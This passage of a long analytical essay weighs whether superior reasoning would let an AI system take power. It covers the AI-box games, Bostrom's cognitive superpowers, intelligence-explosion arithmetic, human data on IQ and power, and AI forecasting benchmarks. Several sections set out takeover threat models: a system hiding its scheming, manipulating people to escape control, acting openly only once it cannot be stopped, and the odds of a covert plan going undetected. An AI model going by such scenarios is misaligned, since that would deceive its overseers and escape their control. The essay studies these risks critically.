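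Even if the comparison supports the claim that thinking eventually brings power, it also does not show that this would happen before anyone could respond. Our species is about 300,000 years old and took up farming only in the last 12,000 years or so. Chimpanzees did not build humans, could not read their messages and had no way to switch them off.

### People who refuse to go along

Most of the other inputs belong to people, so the hardest test of premise 1 is whether reasoning can get people to cooperate. Adam Elkus thinks that clever people overrate their chances of doing this. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), he borrows Carl von Clausewitz's military term "friction" for the ways the world resists a plan, and argues that other people are its greatest source. For example, Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine almost alone and depended on subordinates who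 had reason to tell him what he wanted to hear. American health authorities had extensive expertise but could not get much of the public to wear masks. Uber and Lyft manage their drivers largely through algorithms, and drivers worked together to trick the software into raising prices.

These cases weaken the argument less than they appear to. Putin's failure was partly one of reasoning, because a better thinker would have discounted flattering reports from frightened subordinates. The mask campaign needed nearly everyone to comply, but a system looking for accomplices needs only a few people and can choose them from millions. The drivers are a better counterexample, since they adapted to the system that was trying to manage them, and a prediction about people can stop being true once they react to it. Elkus himself says his objections do not decisively refute the takeover stories.

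Trust may be a more serious obstacle than unpredictability. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* describes power as a partly non-transferable asset, and suggests that voters often avoid a brilliant schemer because they can more easily check that a simpler, more principled leader will serve their interests. On this account, better reasoning can make an agent less trusted if other people know about it. A good enough schemer might hide the scheming from one person for an afternoon, but it is much harder to hide it for years from people who are actively checking.

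James Fodor, a critic of takeover scenarios, argues that leaders such as Napoleon won loyalty through their presence, speeches and record of success, and that a system communicating by text or video would struggle to do the same. It could work through a human front man, but then it would depend on him. If it paid people instead, governments could freeze the bank accounts it used. Fodor also asks how an AI system would learn to manipulate people.

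One reader who replied to Fodor pointed out that many people in history ruled from behind a throne, though some lost their power when the person on the throne stopped listening. The reader expected advanced systems to learn persuasion by reading the whole internet and talking with millions of people. That answer has held up well, because companies now train their systems on huge amounts of text and sell conversation with them as a product. How persuasive the systems are has to be measured, and neither Fodor nor his critic had much evidence.

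### The AI-box games

People often told Yudkowsky that a dangerous AI could simply be kept in a "box", a computer connected to the world only by a text channel to a human gatekeeper. In 2002 he began to test this with a game in which he played the AI and a volunteer who was confident of resisting him played the gatekeeper. They talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep engaging in the conversation but could refuse to open the box for any reason or none, and won by holding out until the end.

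The first two gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for larger sums, won one and lost two, and then stopped. The players agreed to keep the conversations private, so nobody else knows what he wrote.

At most, the games show that a sane person can be talked into opening the box, not how often this would happen. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases in five games would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. But they were volunteers from a small community already interested in the subject, and they knew that nothing terrible would follow if they gave in, which a real gatekeeper would not know. Without the transcripts, outsiders cannot tell whether what persuaded them would work on someone guarding a real system. On the other hand, Yudkowsky is human, so his two defeats do not set an upper limit on what a superintelligence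 could do.

The games are also somewhat less relevant now, because they are based on the assumption that people will confine a powerful AI and that it will have to persuade them to release it. But Andon Labs gave Luna a budget and a way to message staff to see what it would do with them.

### Thinking better than everyone together

Premise 2 requires a system to be smarter than whole institutions, as well as any individual. Armies, central banks and intelligence agencies each combine the thinking of thousands of people, and a system has to outthink all of them to overcome their opposition.

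Bostrom's name for abilities on this scale is "cognitive superpowers". An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world. *Superintelligence 8* lists the six that he considers most useful to an AI trying to take control:

- intelligence amplification, which it would use to make itself smarter
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
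- social manipulation, for winning support and getting free of human control
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure
- technology research, for developing weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover

Intelligence amplification and strategizing are mostly cognition, social manipulation is a form of persuasion, and hacking and economic productivity are ways to get resources. A system with all six would have most of the other inputs by definition, so the more substantive claim is that a system could start with one and use it to get the rest. For example, a system very good at AI research might build the social skills it lacked. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that a master manipulator could get human researchers to improve it, and that a master hacker with ordinary social skills could steal enough money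 to hire them.

These conversions are believable mostly because Bostrom sets the level of skill so high. A system that could out-hack the rest of the world combined would not be short of money for long. But a system slightly better than the best human hacker would still face thousands of defenders, many with their own AI tools, and might not manage a second big theft.

Both works rely on an *intelligence explosion* to explain how a system could get so far ahead. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. The smarter machines would then find further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. In his essay, Bostrom imagines a version that takes weeks or even hours.

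Suppose the first redesign takes 12 months, each redesign doubles the system's speed at this work, and the work never gets harder. The redesigns then take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and an unlimited number of them fit into 24 months. But if each redesign is twice as hard as the one before, every one takes 12 months and there is no explosion. And if 6 of the original 12 months go on test runs that better thinking cannot shorten, no redesign takes less than 6 months. An explosion therefore depends on how quickly the problems get harder and how much time is spent waiting for test runs.

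Fodor's more basic objection, in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), is that Bostrom switches between three meanings of intelligence: the ability to do nearly all the mental tasks humans can do, a single quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. Fodor thinks a system with the full range of human abilities could very likely gain all six superpowers, but he sees no reason why a mixture of separate abilities should grow explosively, since there may be no single thing to increase. A single quantity could grow explosively, but a system might score very high on it and still be useless at building AI or managing people.

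A reader answered that a system could improve several abilities at once, and that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all human reasoning ability. Later evidence supports the reader more than Fodor. AI systems trained largely on text now prove theorems, repair operating systems and interview baristas, so one general method has produced many separate abilities. But these abilities are very uneven, and a system that is superhuman at proofs and mediocre at running a shop does not support the argument that superior reasoning is enough.

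Premise 2 is only that such a system is possible, and it looks fairly strong. No known evidence suggests that human brains, alone or in groups, are near the limit of good thinking. It is much less clear how soon a system could outthink all of civilization, including everyone else's AI systems.

### Getting there before anyone responds

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) tries to convey what it would be like to be on the losing side against a superintelligence. In the story, humans are the superintelligence. They have an average IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to flicker, sending about one bit per second. After six or seven weeks they have received half a megabyte, which turns out to be a picture from another universe. Another picture arrives every ten years. In the time between pictures, they work out much of the other universe's physics and then the psychology of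 its inhabitants, who are running our universe as a simulation and are not very bright.

The humans pretend to be stupid, talk the aliens into giving them internet access, and arrange for an alien to do some laboratory work for them. This takes three days in alien time, and the aliens never suspect anything.

Yudkowsky draws the moral that even Einstein made very poor use of the evidence he had. In principle, each bit of information can rule out half the remaining possibilities, so 30 bits can pick out one possibility in a billion, and people fall far short of that. How much a real system could infer from limited data is a question about the limits of prediction. Speed is the more important feature of the story for premise 3.

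Three alien days equal half a billion human years, so the humans think about 60 billion times faster than their captors. Amodei's "powerful AI" works at 10 to 100 times human speed, so three days would give it between one and ten months of thinking time. That is a large advantage, but far smaller than the one in the story. The humans in the story also need the aliens' scientific papers, money and laboratories, and a helper to do physical work. They get all of these because the author made the aliens slow and gullible. The story clearly illustrates premises 2 and 3, but it is not evidence for either.

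Bostrom describes a similar sequence in more general terms. Researchers build a system that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. Eventually it does most of that work, and an intelligence explosion follows. The system then behaves well while it secretly makes a long-term plan and, if necessary, escapes human control. It acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Fodor says Bostrom's main argument that the system would gain a decisive advantage is that its intelligence would rise rapidly. A slower rise would give people time to realize what was happening and other systems time to catch up.

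Secrecy is hard to maintain over a long plan. If a system has an 80 percent chance of getting through each step of a four-step plan undetected, its chance of completing all four is about 41 percent. Three independent attempts would raise its chance of succeeding at least once to about 79 percent. But the attempts would not be independent, because people who catch a system stealing money will watch it more closely or turn it off.

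Fodor's wider critique of takeover scenarios focuses on how long it takes to make things. He objects to stories in which an AI system quickly invents new weapons or microscopic machines, because new technology requires precise factories, special materials, repeated testing and practical skill, none of which comes from thought alone. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. He also doubts that more thinking would speed up science much. Published research has grown enormously over the past seventy years without an obvious acceleration in progress, and several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they were all waiting for the same earlier results. A system might eventually get around these limits by reorganising human society,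 but Fodor notes that this would require the control it was trying to get.

The same reader who defended rule from behind the throne compared developing technology to speedrunning, in which expert players finish a video game far faster than players who are only good. Engineers also build something much faster once they have built it before. On this view, a good enough thinker would need far fewer experiments, and a system would need only one technology to be this easy to develop. The reader expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of tiny machines to take between a day and five years.

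Fodor also expected such machines to take years, so he and the reader disagree mainly about the short end of that range, where the evidence favours Fodor. A speedrunner has usually played the same game thousands of times, so speedrunning is a better example of practice than of raw intelligence. The claim that one easy technology would be enough is stronger, but most of the candidates need similar laboratories and factories, so whatever delays one will probably delay the others. Still, Fodor's examples do not prove that everything dangerous takes years. An attacker could choose something much simpler than a fighter jet, which is one of the most complicated things people make and had to satisfy several governments and keep its pilot alive.

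### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument depends most on premise 3, about getting the other inputs in time. Premise 1 is quite believable if the system has unlimited time and no opponents, because a good enough thinker could earn money, make friends and eventually get things built. Premise 2 is believable as a claim about what is possible, and has become more so each year. Neither premise implies that reasoning is the constraint that matters when people are trying to stop the system. If people notice in time, the outcome depends on whether they still control the money, staff and machines the system needs. If they don't notice in time, even a slow and clumsy way of acquiring those things might be enough.

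Premise 3 also has the weakest support. The chimpanzee comparison is not evidence for it, the alien story includes it as an assumption, and the AI-box games cover only one early step. The best case for it relies on the intelligence explosion, which depends on how much of AI research consists of waiting.

A system could also get its inputs in time without being fast or secretive if people gave them to it. Companies already give AI agents money, accounts and staff because they hope to profit. Someone could therefore reject premise 3 as Yudkowsky and Bostrom understand it and still worry about a takeover. Superior reasoning would then explain only part of the system's power, because much of it would come from the people who supplied the inputs.

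## What powerful people show about intelligence and power

The people who run countries and large companies are rarely the best reasoners in them, so intelligence seems to explain less about power among humans than it does about the power humans have over apes. Dwarkesh Patel based an argument about AI on this observation in May 2026. Unlike most arguments about superintelligence, his rests partly on claims that researchers can check. For decades the Swedish, Finnish and Norwegian armed forces tested the reasoning of most young men, and economists and sociologists have since matched the scores with the men's later incomes and jobs.

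### Authority, trust and automated firms

Patel points out that physicists are not running the world. If intelligence means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and he suspects that extreme power correlates more with height than with this kind of intelligence. He thinks games like Go and Diplomacy have misled people because their designers made them reward little besides strategic reasoning. Outside games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because the American government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate, regardless of what his brain could achieve on its own.

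Patel applies this to AI. Companies make their systems smarter by training them on particular tasks that customers will pay for, such as coding. He argues that skill at such tasks is not strongly correlated with power, so a system could become superb at science and technology without becoming powerful. His argument is about current training, and he accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has.

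Patel also thinks intelligence does much more for societies than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. A smarter society cooperates and saves more, and can organise projects as complicated as a space shuttle. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone.

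A firm that outcompetes its rivals gains their customers and much of their money, and it often does so through better planning. But it still needs customers who keep buying, courts that enforce its contracts and a government that lets it trade. Other people can withdraw this support, at least until they depend on the firm too heavily to risk it.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote AI as Normal Technology, reach a similar view with a different argument. They divide intelligence into capability, roughly what a system can do, and power, the ability to change one's environment. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them using this division to rebut the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of working with AI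 and controlling it.

They argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A system that rewrote its own code might become a better diagnostician, but it would still have no licence to practise medicine. This is why they pay little attention to self-improvement, on which the idea of an intelligence explosion depends. They also recommend that the limits lie outside the system, but a limit such as a licensing rule restrains AI only as long as people enforce it.

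Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that biology sets the level of human ability. The blogger Scott Alexander had objected that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to make people as good as possible at forecasting. They replied that they had never imagined someone from the savanna could predict modern elections. Modern forecasters are good because they have polls, training and computers, and better AI will make them better still.

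This fits Henrich's evidence that humans owe their success more to inherited knowledge than to individual cleverness. But comparing AI with people who use AI can hide a change in who does the work, because a team of one person and one AI system may get better every year while the person contributes less. AI systems can use tools too, so tools do not give people a lasting advantage. People have a more durable advantage in owning the tools and holding legal authority, which is power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense rather than capability.

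### Test scores and income

The military tests measured reasoning with problems on words, shapes and patterns. The Swedish forces sorted the results into nine bands. Researchers usually report differences in *standard deviations*, a measure of spread. About one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above the average.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive ability scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers as saying that extreme success is due more to "family resources or luck" than to ability.

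The Swedish plateau, which would support Patel's argument, does not appear in neighbouring Finland or Norway. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) ran the same comparison on Finnish records. The Finnish and Swedish curves looked alike for the lower 90 percent of earners, but the Finnish curve became steeper towards the top. Terviö could not explain the difference. He then studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1 percent of earners scored one standard deviation above median earners in both countries, and men with the lowest scores were almost absent from the top.

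Even in Finland, though, high earners were not an intellectual elite. Terviö reports that the average score among the top 1 percent of earners was at the 80th percentile of all the male conscripts tested.

### Chief executives and politicians

Income is only a rough measure of power. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2017) studies people who direct the work of others. It uses test results at age 18 for 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The data cover cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's rating of "non-cognitive ability", which is higher for men who take responsibility, persist, show initiative and are emotionally stable.

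The table compares all the men with the median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion). The last column follows from the meaning of a median. Half of these executives came from the top 17 percent in cognitive ability and half from the other 83 percent, so a man in the top group was about five times as likely to get such a job as a man in the rest.

| Trait at age 18 | Share of men below the median large-company chief executive | Chance of such a job for men above that level, relative to men below it |
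|---|---|---|
| Height | 74% | about 3 times |
| Cognitive ability | 83% | about 5 times |
| Non-cognitive ability | 92% | about 12 times |
| All three combined | 95% | 19 times |

Cognitive ability was a better predictor than height of which of these men would run a large company, contrary to Patel's suspicion, but non-cognitive ability was a better predictor than either. The combined measure gives non-cognitive ability 58 percent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. Adams and colleagues derived these weights from the appointments, so the combined measure unsurprisingly predicts them best.

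Even with a nineteenfold advantage, almost no one becomes the chief executive of a large company. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. About 18,000 of them went into management, more than a hundred for every man who ran a large company. The three traits account for only about a tenth of these chief executives' extra pay.

Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. But high cognitive ability by itself is not necessary, since by their figures 31 percent of large-company chief executives scored in the bands that held the lower three-quarters of the population.

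Politicians show a similar pattern. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked the Swedish military tests to records of everyone who ran for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man in cognitive ability, the same as chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees, and members of parliament scored 0.84 above. The gap between politicians and their own brothers was 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and the population, so family background explains only a minor part of politicians' higher scores.

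Average cognitive scores rose with political rank, from unsuccessful candidates to elected councillors, then mayors, then members of parliament. Members of parliament outscored mayors even though Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, since municipalities run schools and elderly care and together spend about a quarter of national income. Doctors, economists and political scientists outscored both groups, but the academics among them had some of the lowest leadership scores. The military assessed leadership separately, and only in men of at least average cognitive ability.

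These results support a moderate version of Patel's claim. People with power over others are clearly brighter than average, but many brighter people have less power, and the difference seems to be partly skill with people. We can learn little from these results about exceptional reasoners, because the top band of the Swedish test covers the best 4 percent, so a future Nobel laureate in physics would have received the same score as the brightest boy in an ordinary class of 25. None of these men held power on the scale of Trump's or Stalin's.

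### Clever nations

Patel takes his contrast between individuals and societies from *National IQ and National Productivity*, by the economist Garett Jones (2011). Within a country, people who score 15 points (one standard deviation) higher on IQ tests earn about 15 percent more. Countries whose average score is 15 points higher are about 150 percent more productive.

Jones thinks clever people mostly benefit their neighbours. They tend to be more patient, so they save more and their country builds up more capital. They cooperate more in experiments where players meet repeatedly. They make it possible to produce things that one worker's mistake would ruin, and they are more likely to vote for policies that favour markets and trade.

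The economist Arnold Kling offers a more mundane explanation in *Great Minds and Hive Minds*. Averaging over groups removes noise, so group averages would correlate more strongly even if clever people did nothing for their neighbours. This is a good objection to comparing correlations, but it does not explain a tenfold difference in the size of the effect, because averaging makes a trend easier to see without making it steeper. Econlib suggests that ideas about fairness narrow pay differences within a country but not between countries, which would make the effect for individuals look too small.

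Wealth may also raise test scores. Jones reviews evidence that arsenic, fluoride and lead lower children's scores, and rich countries can afford cleaner water. He estimates that lead could be lowering the average score in one group of Filipino children by 15 points. His national averages come from data that the psychologist Richard Lynn assembled, partly from whatever classrooms researchers happened to test. Many researchers consider these averages unreliable for poor countries.

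Patel's broader point doesn't depend on those averages. Jones notes that the average wages of immigrants to the United States from different Asian countries differ by only 20 to 30 percent, while productivity in their home countries differs enormously. Immigrants aren't a random sample of their home populations, but the comparison still suggests that much of what a person can produce depends on the surrounding society, whether or not its average IQ is the reason.

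### From people to AI systems

Some reasons clever people lack power, such as the shortage of top jobs, would not apply to an AI system. When a hundred well-qualified managers compete to run each large company, most must miss out, even if ability helps a lot. Luck probably also plays a major role, according to a University of Amsterdam (2023) account of the Swedish income study. Looking only at the winners therefore understates how much ability helps someone who has it.

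Many gifted people also don't want power. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think much of society's brightest talent may not want the pressure and uncertainty of a chief executive's job. This can't be the whole explanation, given the 18,000 men who did choose management. But the career of a physicist who never sought office doesn't show what an equally clever person who wanted power could achieve. An AI system's goals, unlike a physicist's, would come from its training and instructions.

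An AI system also wouldn't have to choose between technical and social skill. In people the two are only loosely correlated. Dal Bó and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between cognitive and leadership scores, where 1 would mean that they always rise together. One reader replied to Patel that an AI trained on the right data could combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people, and that thousands of copies could pursue the same goals. Patel can fairly respond that training in coding does not produce this combination. But given his concession about digital minds, whether his conclusion holds depends on what companies choose to train, and they already sell systems that negotiate, interview and manage staff.

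The range of human ability creates a deeper problem. If Jones's figures held without limit, a worker ten standard deviations above the average would earn only about 4 times the average wage (1.15^10). A society ten standard deviations above the average would be about 9,500 times as productive as an average one (2.5^10).

Neither number is a forecast, because IQ ranks people against one another. A score ten standard deviations above everyone has no agreed meaning, and nobody has observed whether the returns to intelligence rise or level off at that point. But the two results are so far apart that a great deal depends on whether an AI system resembles one very clever person or a society of them. Patel's contrast between Trevithick and Britain therefore partly weakens his own argument, since an AI system with enough computing power can make a thousand copies of itself, as Trevithick could not.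 Britain also had courts, banks, coal mines and centuries of accumulated trust, so to form a society like it, the copies would have to work well together and either borrow such institutions from people or build their own.

The human cases are most informative about an AI system that has to work through people. Trump would lose his power if officials stopped obeying him, and a system that relied on human staff and bank accounts would be vulnerable in the same way, however well it reasoned. No president or chief executive has ever been able to do without human cooperation, so we can learn almost nothing from them about a system that could.

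## Limits on what reasoning can predict and discover

Even a system that needed nobody's cooperation would have to predict the results of its actions. Better reasoning greatly improves some predictions but barely helps with others, because even a well-reasoned forecast can fail if necessary information is missing, if tiny errors grow until the forecast is useless, or if the answer takes too long to compute.

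### Missing data, chaos and costly computation

The *irreducible error* of a prediction is the error that remains however well someone uses the available data. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen voters which of two candidates they prefer. In a close race, the result will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the truth. Better reasoning about those 1,000 answers can't remove the remaining error, because they don't contain the views of the people who weren't asked. The error is irreducible only for those data, so more data can lower it. Asking about 4,000 voters would halve it, and data from past elections or economic figures might also help.

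Yudkowsky's point that 30 bits can pick out one possibility in a billion similarly holds only if the bits bear on the question. A million photographs of a closed safe contain a vast number of bits, but none about the combination. Anyone who wants the combination has to try numbers or find out where the owner wrote it down.

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow until the forecast fails. Suppose a forecaster knows today's temperatures to within 0.01 degrees, the error doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once it is off by 10 degrees. The error has to grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten days, since 2^10 is 1,024. Instruments a thousand times better would add about ten more days, because the error would have to grow by another factor of a thousand. To forecast a year ahead, the forecaster would have to know today's temperatures to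 more than a hundred decimal places. Better reasoning can improve the model of the atmosphere, but even with a perfect model, the measurement errors would still grow until the forecast failed.

Chaos limits what an agent can predict and achieve less than it might seem. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in Stockholm on a particular day next July, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January. An agent that can act may not need a long forecast, because it can observe often and adjust its actions. A sailor, for example, adjusts the sails as the wind changes instead of predicting the wind for the whole voyage. This approach requires sensors and some means of acting, which reasoning alone does not supply.

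The amount of computation a problem requires is the hardest of these limits to judge. A delivery van can visit 20 stops in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, and a computer that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years to try them all. With 25 stops, it would need almost 500 million years. Yet firms plan longer routes every morning, using methods that rule out most orders without checking them and find a route close to the best. Genewein and colleagues count complexity theory among the limits on any superintelligence, but they note that these limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing.

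Some supposed limits also turn out not to exist. Many computer scientists assumed that the time needed to solve a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted this hypothesis. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Nobody knows a shortcut for some other problems, such as finding a 128-bit encryption key. Trying every possible key at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10 billion billion years, although a thief might get the key from someone who has it.

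In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the philosopher Francis Heylighen (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the explosion of possibilities. He points out that even a shopper with a list of 24 criteria cannot calculate exactly how good each product is. In the open world, he argues, no physical computer could evaluate every outcome, so nobody can write down a complete formula for what an agent should value. He thinks this also rules out the scenario in which an AI system seeks power because power serves almost any goal. The claim about complete formulas is convincing, but the conclusion about power does not follow. Shoppers choose products without exact calculations, and companies pursue profit without evaluating every possible future, so an AI system could also pursue power by approximation.

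### Whether good reasoners are already near the best possible

François Chollet expects diminishing returns because he thinks of intelligence as a ratio, roughly how efficiently an agent turns information into skill. Nobody can get more out of information than it contains, so the ratio has an optimum. He compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder, and a ball that is already quite round cannot get much rounder. He accepts that individual people fall somewhat short of the optimum and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

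Theory supports his claim that an optimum exists. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which gets the highest possible score on the measure of intelligence that Hutter and Legg proposed. But no computer can run AIXI, and the theory does not show how close people come to it. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts the intelligence of many AI systems working together.

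Being near the optimum might also matter less than Chollet suggests. If a plan has 1,000 steps that must all go right, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing it. At 99.9 percent, an agent's chance is 37 percent. An improvement that seems marginal on short tests can therefore decide whether long projects succeed. Real projects allow some correction along the way, which narrows the gap between the two agents.

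The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argue that sophisticated methods gain less over simple ones the further ahead they try to predict, because noise increases. An elaborate weather model easily beats a rule of thumb for tomorrow, but for a day six months away both do little better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman infer that AI's advantage will be greatest on tasks with short horizons and clear goals. An AI system with long-term plans of its own would then have little advantage over people who make their own plans and use AI tools for the short-range work.

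This would help explain why the best reasoners don't run most companies. But long-range success does not always require long-range prediction. A chess player who cannot foresee the fortieth move can still pick moves that leave more good options open, and someone unsure what the next decade will bring can still save money and make allies. Small short-term gains also compound. A trader who grew a fund by 1 percent a week would have about 175 times the original sum after ten years, without forecasting more than a week ahead, though in practice rivals would copy the method or the opportunities would run out. Barak and Edelman's argument also assumes that people have short-range tools about as good as the AI system's, and that those tools serve the people who use them.

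Noah Smith replies to Chollet that people may have mistaken complicated patterns for noise. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language and made little progress, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone finding the rules. Smith calls such patterns "cloud laws" because they are too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain, and he suggests that turbulent air, plasma and economies might follow some of them. If he is right, AI may be able to reduce some of the prediction error that looks irreducible to people.

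Language was an unusually favourable case, though, because the models had trillions of words to learn from. Historians have only a few hundred major wars to study, fought under very different conditions. Cloud laws are therefore more likely to help with turbulence, where sensors and simulations can produce as many examples as needed, than with predicting how a particular government would respond to a threat.

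### Forecasting elections and wars

In AI as Normal Technology (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They think good human teams are already close to the irreducible error because they can extract almost everything useful from the available data, whereas in chess sheer computation gives a machine a decisive advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard the irreducible error as fixed, since better polls or better training would improve forecasts.

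The forecasting platform Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the professionals gave it. If the professionals gave an event 60 percent and the bots gave it 49 percent, and it happened, the bots would score about −20. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average scores.

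| Contest | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically significant win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots would score −0.26 by giving 59.8 percent to an event that the professionals put at 60 percent. The individual rankings favored the professionals more clearly. In spring, professionals took nine of the top ten places. In summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten, so the best bot beat six of the ten professionals. Adding weaker bots did not help, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

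Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from 20 August, when a bot called laertes was first with 661 points and a person was second with 621. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places when the cup ended in September, and that no AI had won it before. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

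The results so far do not refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor said AI would not clearly exceed trained teams, and in the team comparison the bots matched them. The cup is weaker evidence, since it ranks individual entrants and the winner of one season may have been lucky. The Metaculus questions also cover much more than geopolitics. In spring they included how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public.

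Other evidence supports this. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records at prediction. In July 2026 it announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the two were probably level. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed in *Not So Fast*. It says AI has not matched its forecasters in its work for clients, though the sample is small. It also objects that an AI system anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, while in one case involving the Federal Reserve, superforecasters kept theirs steady and were right. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but it correctly notes that Metaculus asks only about the near future, and a takeover plan might depend on predictions over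 years.

There are also reports of AI systems doing much better than parity. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) relays a start-up founder's claim that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Alexander believes the claim, but a bot can profit by reacting to news faster than other traders, without being better than a careful team at judging what will happen. We are also more likely to hear about bots that made money than about those that didn't.

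Whether AI has passed the test depends a good deal on how the test is worded. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of November 2026, AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans working without AI assistance. The best bot's win over six of ten professionals arguably meets that standard, but it does not meet Narayanan and Kapoor's, which is about teams with tools.

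Parity could mean that forecasts have reached a ceiling, or that the bots are passing the human level on their way up. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* expects the answer to be clear in a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor will look right, at least about short-range questions, if the bots' score stays near zero while the underlying models keep improving, and they will have been wrong if the bots pull well ahead. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer was much too small to be evidence for either explanation.

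A ceiling on forecasting accuracy would also be weaker evidence of AI's limits than it might seem. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that Alexander extrapolates the bots' progress too readily, but also that he would give Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit if irreducible error stopped that progress. A limit on predicting elections is little evidence of a limit on designing chips. A bot that is only as accurate as a team of experts would still be more useful, because it can answer thousands of questions in the time the team spends on a few. In a takeover, a ceiling would leave the system unsure how governments would react, but governments would be just as unsure about the system's next move.

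### Proofs and experiments

AI has outdone people most dramatically in mathematics, which is unusual in that a proof can be checked without experiments or observations. If a system proposes 10,000 false proofs and one correct one, a proof-checking program can find the correct one, and the failures use only computing time. The system can also learn from each failure immediately. Missing data and chaos are not obstacles, because the axioms and definitions contain everything the proof needs.

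The AI-assisted proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can't be used to predict what a particular river will do next week, because that depends on measurements of the river. Genewein and colleagues note that when a simulation is not precise enough, an experiment has to run in real time, and they give the weather, organisms, economies and societies as examples. A system could therefore be far better at mathematics than any mathematician and still have to wait as long as everyone else for cell cultures to grow.

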